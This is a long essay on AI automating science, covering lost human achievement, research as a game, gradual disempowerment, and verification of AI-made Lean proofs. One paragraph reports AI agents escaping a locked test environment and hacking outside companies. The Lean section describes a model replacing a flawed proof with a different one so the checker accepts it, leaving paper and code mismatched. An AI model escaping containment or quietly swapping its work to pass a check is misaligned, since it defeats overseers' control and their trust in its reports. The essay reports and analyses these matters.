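In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm used Bradford's work to describe an "achievement gap", which occurs when a machine takes over the work that used to make a result somebody's achievement. They judge an achievement by the value of what the person produces, her part in causing it, the effort and time she puts in, and how freely she chose to do it. Automation may not affect how freely she chooses, but it tends to reduce the other three.

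How much people lose depends on the jobs left to them. The laboratory staff in the ripasudil project contributed more than they achieved, because Robin had picked the drugs and outlined the test. Someone who only loaded samples when prompted on a screen would achieve almost nothing, though she would still contribute.

People who direct the machines keep more of the achievement, though not all of it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, achieved something remarkable, but they didn't work out its winning moves, some of which surprised them. OpenAI's staff are in a similar position if their model found its Navier–Stokes proof with as little help as they reportedly first claimed.

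One could reply that most great discoveries are team efforts and that everyone on the team shares in the achievement. This helps people whose work is essential, but Danaher and Nyholm suspect that it will seem empty to those whose role automation has made marginal.

### Refusing to build the replacement

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who works on AI methods like those used to automate science, concludes that researchers shouldn't build systems that make them redundant. In *Please, don't automate science!*, Togelius (2025) describes a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where the speakers discussed how to replace people at every level of research. He told the speakers that what they were doing was evil. The room was full of young researchers who loved their work, and he asked why the panel wanted to take it from them.

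Togelius opposes "strong" automation, in which people have no important roles, but doesn't object to "weak" automation, in which they keep some. When a panellist asked whether he would choose the joy of science over a cure for cancer, he answered that people will cure cancer eventually, and that an earlier cure isn't worth having if it means nobody can ever do science again.

Under that answer, patients would die while they waited. The people who would gain most directly are also few. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, little more than one for every thousand people. Togelius could reply that the loss would be permanent and would affect every later generation. He also applies the argument to art, music and other creative work, so it would cover many more people.

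Bradford's theory only partly supports Togelius. She counts subsistence farming, raising a family and serious carpentry as lives of achievement, so people who lost research could still achieve a great deal. Togelius needs research to offer something that these don't, and he says it does, because he considers expanding humanity's knowledge the most meaningful thing people can do. In *Making AI Political*, posted three weeks later, he adds that most people want to feel that society depends on them, at least in some small way. So he wants to protect contribution as well as participation, and would still call it a disaster if people were free to do research but no one needed it.

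### Living well without being needed

Danaher (2019) shares Togelius's premise but is far more hopeful. He argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He admits that automation also threatens achievement outside work. People could merge with machines to stay relevant, but he thinks this is risky and less desirable than it first appears. He prefers a retreat into virtual worlds.

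Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, explains what the retreat would involve. People would leave scientific discovery and the relief of suffering largely to machines, and spend their time with family and friends and on games. One of his arguments is about craft. A master furniture-maker or chess player finds satisfaction in the skill itself, and the need to earn money often spoils it. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who no longer needed publications to get a job could spend ten years on a problem simply because she liked it. (She would still need an income, and Danaher assumes that everyone gets a fair share of the wealth that machines create.)

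He also suggests that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer, nobody should insist on driving at the risk of other people's lives. By the same reasoning, research purely for its own sake suits mathematics much better than medicine. A mathematician who proves a theorem for her own satisfaction endangers nobody, but a doctor who repeated a completed drug trial because she enjoyed running trials would put patients at risk.

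In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose needs human effort. One of his answers is difficulty that people choose for themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that people in such a utopia could ask a machine to teleport them up Everest, but that climbers today could already hire a helicopter, and they regard that as cheating. Difficulty of this kind is less likely to satisfy someone who wants to make a mark on the world.

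According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom also considers a "gift of purpose", in which a friend requires you personally to do something. For example, a student might ask her old supervisor for a proof he worked out himself. He would really be needed, because no machine could supply one. But Togelius wants scientists to be needed because the world lacks their results, and a friend's request can't make them needed in that way.

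### Research as a game

Danaher borrows his definition of a game from Bernard Suits's philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper*. In the short version, playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In the fuller version, players pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways to reach it, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and players accept these rules because the activity isn't possible without them.

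In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas), Thomas Hurka gives two reasons why such an odd activity might be valuable. The rules make success difficult, and difficulty is one source of value. Players also choose the activity because it is difficult, and choosing something good for the property that makes it good is valuable too. A ball in a hole is worthless, so all the value lies in the process. Curing a disease has a valuable product, and the process can be valuable as well. According to the New Statesman (2019), a cure is even more admirable if it was hard to find.

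Not everyone puts difficulty first. *Games and the Good Life* explains that John Tasioulas, who wrote one of the two parts of *Games and the Good*, thinks play has to be good before achievement within a game can be. On his view, an afternoon of easy, playful mathematics could be worthwhile, whereas on Hurka's it would lack most of what makes a game worth playing. Hurka (2022) discusses a third view, C. Thi Nguyen's, on which players value the aesthetic qualities of their own activity, such as elegance. Mathematicians often praise proofs for the same qualities.

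Research can fit Suits's definition. Suppose a machine has published a proof and a mathematician decides to find her own without reading it. Her goal is a correct proof, her rule forbids reading the machine's proof, and she accepts the rule so that she can search for one herself. This example also helps with an objection that Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) attributes to the philosopher Yorke. Suits says that people should start designing the games of utopia now, but Yorke replies that nobody knows clearly what those games would be, so the utopia is unintelligible. At least one of them is easy to describe, because students already play it whenever they do an exercise without looking at the answers.

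Suits himself doubted that people would be content with a life of games. The inhabitants of his utopia can instantly have anything they want, including complete scientific understanding. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines that they come to find a life of mere games scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, treat the computers as enemies and finally outlaw them. In time everyone believes that the science game is vital work.

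### Proving a theorem that a machine has already proved

The people in Suits's story are pretending, because they believe the world needs their results. A mathematician isn't pretending if she proves a conjecture knowing that an AI system proved it a week earlier. By Bradford's test she has achieved something, since the work was hard, she did it competently and it produced her own proof. Copying the machine's argument in her own notation would be more like taking the helicopter.

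Her proof may still be worth less than if she had come first, though she could perhaps claim to be the first person to find one. Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest without bottled oxygen in 1978, 25 years after the first ascent, and climbers still honour them for being the first to do it that way. Mathematicians could likewise honour the first proof found without AI, though it would be hard to tell whether someone had privately consulted a model.

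*Usefulness* is mostly lost too. Once a theorem has a trusted proof, others can rely on it, and a second proof adds little for them unless it is simpler or extends to more cases.

*Novelty* can last longer. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. About fifty years later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős proved it without complex analysis, which the earlier proofs had relied on. Selberg received a Fields Medal in 1950, partly for this work, although mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. But an AI system that could produce ten different proofs of a theorem might leave mathematicians few new ones to find, and they would then have only the value of the process.

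Philosophers disagree about how much that is worth. Bradford measures difficulty by the effort a particular person has to make. Von Kriegstein objects that, on this account, Michael Phelps achieved no more by winning Olympic gold than a third-grader does by swimming a mile within an hour. On the same account, a student who struggled with a textbook exercise could achieve as much as Selberg. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) instead explains the value of achievements by competition. If that is right, it matters whether machines count as competitors. Mathematicians who measure themselves against a stronger machine will have achieved little, but they may have achieved a lot if they measure themselves only against other people.

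### What happened in chess

Chess players mostly compare themselves with other people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human, but people have kept playing. Chess.com, founded in 2005, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, though that figure counts accounts, not active players. Much of the growth came from the pandemic and a popular television series. It shows that strong machines needn't drive people away from a game, though not that they attract people to it.

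Professional chess survived too. Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion at eighteen in December 2024, in a match with a $2.5 million prize fund. But individual players can still become discouraged. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one.

Chess is only a partial precedent for research. A championship decides which person plays best, and a computer's strength doesn't settle that. But a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can get the answer from a machine. Chess sponsors and spectators pay to see people compete, whereas most funders of research want results. Organisers can ban computers from a tournament without harming anyone else, but a ban on machine-made medicines would deprive patients of treatments.

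The International Mathematical Olympiad already resembles chess in this way. Teenagers compete to solve problems that the organisers have already solved, and few people would call the contest a pretence. Universities could set up similar contests for adults, and some mathematicians would enjoy them. When a panellist at NeurIPS suggested that people might do science as a hobby, as they play chess, Togelius answered that he loves games but doesn't find them as meaningful as advancing human knowledge.

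### Interpreting what the machines discover

People may have a role in science between hobbyist and original discoverer. In a short story in *Nature*, Ted Chiang (2000) imagines a journal editorial written 25 years after the last human scientist submitted original research. Genetically enhanced "metahumans" now do all the science and share it directly between brains, in a form that other people can't receive. Some human scientists have left the field. The rest practise "hermeneutics", interpreting the metahumans' work. They decipher translated publications, take devices apart to learn the principles behind them, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

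Critics in the story compare interpreting metahuman research to Native Americans trying to smelt bronze when they could easily get European steel. The editorial replies that people are not competing with metahumans and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. Interpretation isn't a game in Danaher's sense, because its product matters. In the story, experiments have confirmed one decipherment of a decade-old work on genetics. Interpretation is also a real achievement on Bradford's account, because it takes great effort and skill.

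The editorial then offers a more practical argument. People might notice applications that metahumans would overlook, such as a therapy that gradually raised an adult's intelligence to the metahuman level, and that possibility "alone justifies the continuation of human research". Even this defence of science without discovery therefore relies partly on the hope that somebody will need human researchers.

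Physicists may recognise Chiang's picture, which 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls "oddly familiar". Michael Rubinstein's 2026 account of the Riemann proof was hermeneutics of almost exactly this kind, except that AI systems helped him. Chiang's interpreters have a role because the metahumans explain their own work so poorly. AI systems that explain their discoveries well could take over the interpreting too, and people who wanted to do it would again be doing it for its own sake.

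### Which tasks people want to keep

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Their five-level Human Agency Scale runs from tasks an AI system does alone, through equal partnership between person and machine, to tasks that can't be done without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most common preference in 45 per cent of the occupations. Workers favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason for automating a task was to free up time for more valuable work, which depends on there still being such work for people to do.

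Evidence about scientists is thinner. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with 125 of them. Of these scientists, 91 per cent wanted more help from AI in their research, and doubts about reliability were the main obstacle in 79 per cent of the interviews. Anthropic sells such help, and scientists who agree to talk to an AI interviewer may like AI more than their colleagues do. If scientists still develop hypotheses and run experiments themselves mainly because they don't trust AI, they may hand over that work too once AI improves.

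The best-known figure used against this case should not be relied on. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) claimed that 82 per cent of scientists in a materials laboratory became less satisfied with their work after the laboratory introduced AI, because they had less chance to be creative. MIT, where the paper's author was a doctoral student, announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

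Most members of the Association for Human Mathematics have promised to do research without AI, which is evidence of what some researchers will give up. But they chose to join a protest, so they can't represent the whole profession. The Stanford and Anthropic figures also don't show how researchers would feel about strong automation, because participants could expect to hand over some tasks and still be needed for others.

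## The case that competition will push people out unless AI is slowed

Scientists may not get to choose which tasks they keep. A biologist may love running experiments, but her laboratory competes for grants. If rival laboratories get more results by giving their experiments to machines, hers may do the same despite her preference. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that under this kind of pressure people could lose their influence over society as a whole, even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its operators ask.

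### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the economy, culture and the state, and mention research only as a field where a similar argument could apply. They argue that large institutions give people roughly what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour and cooperation. They suspect that the second reason matters more. For example, a government has a reason to pay for schools if it needs educated workers, and to extend political rights if it needs willing soldiers.

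They point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue or similar income, to show what happens when the need is weaker. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. The whole argument has four steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI systems come to supply the work.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
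4. Institutions that keep people in charge anyway are slower or more expensive, so they lose out to those that don't.

### A laboratory, a journal and a national programme

The head of a laboratory needs students and technicians, so she has to train them, credit them and listen when they say an experiment is pointless, because they can leave if she doesn't. If AI agents and robots did their work, she might still listen to them out of decency, but the laboratory would run just as well if she didn't.

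Training could decline first, and a profession could lose a skill before any machine has mastered it. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A supervisor who thinks AI will analyse all cell-sorting data in three years has little reason to spend two years teaching a student to do it.

Researchers who use AI already seem to do better than those who don't. *Peer review in the age of machines* (Kukula, 2026) cites a preprint in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. Using AI also doesn't mean replacing colleagues. But if committees promote people for the number of papers they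 publish, a scientist who refuses a tool that produces more papers is taking a risk.

A journal needs researchers to review papers, usually without pay. Reviewers have to be able to follow a paper, so authors have to write papers that people can understand. The journal's need for labour therefore also protects understanding. That need is becoming harder to meet. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire*, AI is increasing submissions, and journals are finding it harder to pick out good work and still decide on time. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports that the editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, has announced that the journal will be able to decide on papers within seven days. Its editors will consider opinions from one associate editor and two AI models. An author who fears being beaten to a result will prefer that to waiting months for volunteers, and slower journals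 will have to match it or lose papers.

Governments fund universities partly because they need scientists for industry, medicine and defence. Scientists can use that need to bargain, for example by moving abroad or refusing to work on a weapon. A government that got most of its discoveries from data centres would need scientists less, much as a state with oil revenue needs its taxpayers less. Rivalry between countries could push governments in this direction, since a country that insisted on human review might fall behind one that didn't. Some scientists might keep more influence than others, and Aiken et al. (2026) warn that uneven access to AI could concentrate power among the few researchers who have the resources.

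Scientists could ask the government to keep paying for human research that it no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with remedies like this, because people who live on state support instead of paying taxes lose economic influence over the state, and the state gains influence over them. A mathematics department that survived on a grant for preserving traditional skills would be in the same position.

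People would keep more leverage in some fields than in others. Drug trials need human volunteers because they test what a drug does to people. Patients could refuse to join trials of drugs that nobody can explain, and a company would have to respond. Mathematicians would have no similar leverage over a company that needs only computers to prove theorems.

### Science organised around AI evaluators

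Journals and funders decide which research counts, so handing their judgement over to AI could change science more than automating any one laboratory would. Heidari and Mohseni summarise Hochberg and Thrall's 2026 *PNAS* paper, *AI will reorganize science. Will research remain a human enterprise?*, as warning that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators.

AI models could come to shape what scientists study without anyone planning it. If a model's score decides which papers an editor reads, authors have a reason to run their drafts past a similar model and change whatever lowers the score. Supervisors would then teach students to write what scores well. After some years, a topic that scores badly may have few specialists left to defend it. Heidari and Mohseni cite Hochberg and Thrall for the idea that scientific judgement passes between generations through mentorship, which suggests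 that such a change would be hard to undo.

One conference, Agents4Science, has already worked partly in this way. *Pandora's Box* reports that three language models scored all 315 submissions. The organisers then asked people to review the 80 papers that passed a threshold, and accepted 48. An original paper that the models scored too low would not have reached the human reviewers.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* warns that if AI systems also write the papers, AI tools could end up reviewing each other's work in a closed loop. Kukula reports that language models acting as reviewers recommended accepting 82 per cent of manuscripts written entirely by AI.

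Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, separates two jobs that people might give an AI reviewer. The first is to look for fake citations or results that don't reproduce. A paper that fails such checks has a real problem, though passing them doesn't make it good. The second is to sort good science from bad by signs that a machine can detect, such as preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it). Hullman objects to treating such signs as enough to judge quality. A scientist who stumbled on something unexpected, for instance, could not have preregistered it.

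*Breaking the gatekeepers* argues that funding panels are biased against unconventional research and that AI could judge proposals on their merit, with less regard for the applicant's institution. The complaint about panels is reasonable, but a scientist rejected by one panel can try another. If every funder used the same model, she would face the same biases each time she applied.

For now, there is little reason to think that removing people improves evaluation. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. Researchers don't seem to want people removed either. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, surveyed authors who had received both human and AI reviews, and they overwhelmingly preferred to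 use AI to check their own work before submission. But better models could change the first finding, and competition can make people abandon a practice they all prefer.

### Two laboratories that both prefer human review

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, use the same AI system and share a fund of $12 million a year. The funder divides it according to how many results each publishes. A laboratory whose scientists review every result publishes 10 a year, and one that drops review publishes 20. Each laboratory values review at $1 million, because review keeps its scientists able to understand and defend their work.

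If both keep review, each gets $6 million in funding and $1 million in value from reviewing. If both drop it, each still gets $6 million in funding but loses the $1 million from reviewing. If only North drops it, North publishes 20 of the 30 results and gets $8 million, while South gets $4 million plus the value of its review. The table shows North's total first, in millions of dollars.

| | South keeps review | South drops review |
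|---|---|---|
| **North keeps review** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **North drops review** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

North is $1 million better off without review, whatever South does. The same is true for South, so both drop review and end up with $6 million each, although both would rather have $7 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Faster AI would strengthen the incentive to drop review. If a laboratory without review could publish 90 results instead of 20, the only laboratory to drop review would win 90 per cent of the fund, or $10.8 million. Its gain from dropping review would rise from $1 million to $3.8 million.

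Now suppose that the original funder requires review and fines any laboratory that skips it. A certain fine of more than $1 million is enough to make both laboratories keep review, and both end up better off than they were without the rule. (If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed $4 million.)

A rule that binds only North leaves it with 5, which is less than it would get with no rule. Covering most laboratories may not be enough either. Suppose there were a third laboratory abroad and the fund rose to $18 million. If the rule bound only North and South and the third laboratory dropped review, North and South would each get $4.5 million in funding, or 5.5 including the value of review. With no rule, all three would drop review and get 6 each.

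The example assumes that the funder pays for volume and that review is worth less than the funding it costs. If the funder divided the money equally, neither laboratory would gain by dropping review. Both laboratories would also keep review without being told to if it caught enough errors to be worth more than $2 million. Human review is likely to become less valuable as AI systems make fewer mistakes.

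### Proposals to slow AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in some areas and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost to a limit, the more people gain by getting round it. Slowing AI itself would reduce that incentive. In 2026 many people in the industry began to support a slowdown, though mainly for other reasons.

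On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

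The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. The letter does not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for preparing early because companies and governments could not start cooperating from nothing in an emergency.

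By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down straight away. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in what models can do, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
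- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, though Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he recognises how hard these would be to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

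Amodei worries mainly about losing control of AI, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, not about who makes discoveries. He also hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he isn't trying to save the work for human biologists. But his proposal would give them time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In that time, which is less than most students need for a doctorate, journals could agree on a rule about human review, or funders could change what they pay for.

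### Slowing AI and slowing its discoveries

A company can slow the development of new models or the release of its existing models' discoveries. If every company had stopped training in December 2026, the models they already had could have kept producing papers. Slower development would therefore do little to help mathematicians absorb OpenAI's October release, though it might spare them a larger one the next year.

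Slower release would help them directly. OpenAI could have published its 722 papers over two years instead of in one day. But a mathematician could then spend those two years on a problem the company had already solved, and a company that held back a cure would do much greater harm. Competition discourages delay here too, as it did over Navier–Stokes, because a rival may publish first.

Companies can also withhold a model while using it themselves. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That might prevent some misuse, but it could be the worst choice for human agency in research, since discoveries would continue while only the company's own staff could direct the system that made them.

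### Objections to the argument and the remedy

Many critics doubt that rivals would slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies calling for restraint are still raising money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and that Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

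This objection is to the remedy, and it assumes step 4 of the argument, that competition overrides what people would prefer. It holds for a company or country that slows down alone, for the same reason that a rule binding only North fails. It is less convincing against a slowdown by all the leaders. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is far behind. If he is right, an agreement between the two companies could gain some time. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China so that the leaders could slow down without losing their lead. That could protect the lead for a while, but it gives China little reason to join the agreement that his last step requires.

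Slowing AI would also lead to avoidable deaths and less economic growth. Amodei acknowledges this, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone could accept all four steps of the argument and still object that slowing AI would do more harm than good. This objection is serious if the purpose is to protect human research, because general-purpose models work in every field. Slowing them to give mathematicians time would also slow the search for drugs, whereas a rule about human review could apply in mathematics and exempt urgent medical work. Amodei can answer the objection better than defenders of human research can, because he wants to slow AI to prevent disasters that could also kill people.

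Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute step 2, the claim that AI will come to supply the work, or at least that it will do so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that new methods spread through society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Thorp, in *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, draws on thirty years in management to make a similar point. He lists technologies, from online courses to electronic health records, that people expected to save money or eliminate jobs, and says none has so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

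The objection that adoption will be slow is fairly strong for hospitals and laboratories, which have to buy equipment, satisfy regulators and wait for cells to grow. It is weaker for mathematics, where a model can go from a list of problems to hundreds of papers without any institution changing first. Slow adoption also doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is explicitly about gradual change. It gives institutions time to adapt, but they may adapt by removing people, as a journal does when it handles too many submissions by using AI reviewers.

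Professions have also upheld norms that required sacrifices, which is evidence against step 4. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the field largely held back until scientists had agreed on safety rules. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registration made it harder to hide unwelcome results, and because the journals acted together, none of them had to fear losing good papers to the others.

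These examples show that people who accept a disadvantage don't always lose to their competitors. But the biologists' pause was short, and the journals controlled something that researchers needed. AI companies need journals much less and, as Heidari and Mohseni note, the scientific community's norms don't bind them in the same way. A norm of human review is therefore more likely to hold in medicine, where a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, than in mathematics, where a company can publish a proof on its own website.

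## Whether people can understand what machines discover

Requiring people to review machine-made results is worth little if they cannot understand them. The hardest case so far is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about sixteen years to finish.

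Length may not be the main obstacle, though. The same reader could finish the shortened version of about 76,000 lines in a month and still not learn why the hypothesis is true, because removing redundant code doesn't show which of the remaining steps contain the new idea.

Mathematicians wanted that idea more than they wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true. Almost nobody doubted it, since computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao explaining that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains something like that, but nobody knows where. She calls this the extraction problem.

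Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have understood the proof before publishing it. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it outrageous to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defends Alpöge by comparing him to someone who found the proof in a library of every possible book and didn't claim to have written it. Events so far support Calegari's view, because other people began shortening and explaining the proof within weeks, which they could not have done if Alpöge had kept it to himself.

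Alessandro Maria Masullo says he wrote his 900-page draft proof without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it and don't yet know whether he is right, but they can ask him what he meant. By contrast, they know that the result of Alpöge's proof is right, but nobody can fully explain it.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks that each step of the proof follows from axioms or from results already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

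The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a public record of the checks on the Riemann proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the five central theorems rely only on three standard axioms. Rebuilding the project on an isolated computer reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof archive exactly. A serious flaw in the logic is therefore very unlikely.

But Lean can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone asks for a natural number, other than 5, that leaves 0 when you subtract 5 from it. Ordinary arithmetic has no such number. Lean will accept 3, because it defines the result of subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one as 0. The proof would be valid even though the formal statement differs from what the person meant.

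This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) shows that people wrote that statement before there was any proof to fit it to. The risk was greater in late November for his Navier–Stokes paper with Tristan Buckmaster. According to Hindustan Times, nobody outside the team had reported checking the paper's statement, and the paper depended on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

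Lean doesn't show why a theorem is true either. In the past, anyone who checked a proof had to follow it, and so came to understand it better. This was still true when people first used Lean on new research. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check an argument of his, which few other people knew the field well enough to judge. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed it after half a year. They had to work through the argument to translate it, and Scholze wrote afterwards that this had taught him more about why his proof worked. When an AI system writes the Lean code, the proof can be checked without anyone having to understand it.

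### A paper that does not match its proof

An ordinary paper published alongside the code may not help readers understand it, because the two may not match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe the mismatch they found between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code.

They begin with a school-level example, the fact that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this fact and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem was true and the code was correct, but a reader who took the code as confirmation of the written proof would have learned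 the wrong factorisation.

In one Navier–Stokes example, a lemma limits how wildly the solution of an equation can vary, given how wildly its input varies. To control a given number of the solution's derivatives, the paper requires control of four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem requires five more. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. In another example, the paper and the code use different arguments to prove different bounds on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two flows, while the code's bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place.

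Bastounis and colleagues explain why such mismatches happen. The AI system keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the quickest way to succeed may be to replace the argument with a different one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People may still be able to resolve the ambiguities in a particular paper.

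The team that found a discrepancy between OpenAI's written proof and its verified proof does not claim that the written one is wrong. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That wouldn't help readers much, because they would still have no explanation of the verified proof, and the written proof would remain unverified.

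The paper is also hard to learn from. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper "is not written for humans". It is only 166 pages long, but it doesn't distinguish the important steps from the routine ones or show how one idea leads to another. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reports that several research groups were still working through the paper and its code in October.

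### When results arrive faster than people can absorb them

A group of experts may need months to understand one difficult proof. If machines keep producing results in the meantime, the experts fall behind even when every result is understandable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems produce 1,000 verified results in the first year and double their output every year, while people can learn to understand 500 results a year. After one year, people understand half of the results. After four years there are 15,000 results (1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 + 8,000), of which people understand 2,000, or about 13 per cent. The table shows how that share would differ if one assumption changed.

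| Change | Results published after four years | Results understood | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | 2,000 | 13% |
| People absorb 1,000 results a year | 15,000 | 4,000 | 27% |
| People absorb 500 in the first year, then double their pace yearly | 15,000 | 7,500 | 50% |
| AI companies release only 1,000 results a year | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| People study the most important results first | 15,000 | 2,000 | 13% overall, but 80% of the important ones |

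Explaining results faster helps permanently only if the pace keeps rising. If people doubled their pace once, to 1,000 results a year, they would still understand only about 1 per cent after ten years, because by then there would be more than a million results. AI explainers might let the pace keep rising for a while, but people have to do some of the learning themselves, and nobody can double their reading speed every year. A better hope is that one idea will explain many results. A theory that accounted for 200 theorems would let people understand all of them with little more effort than it takes to understand one.

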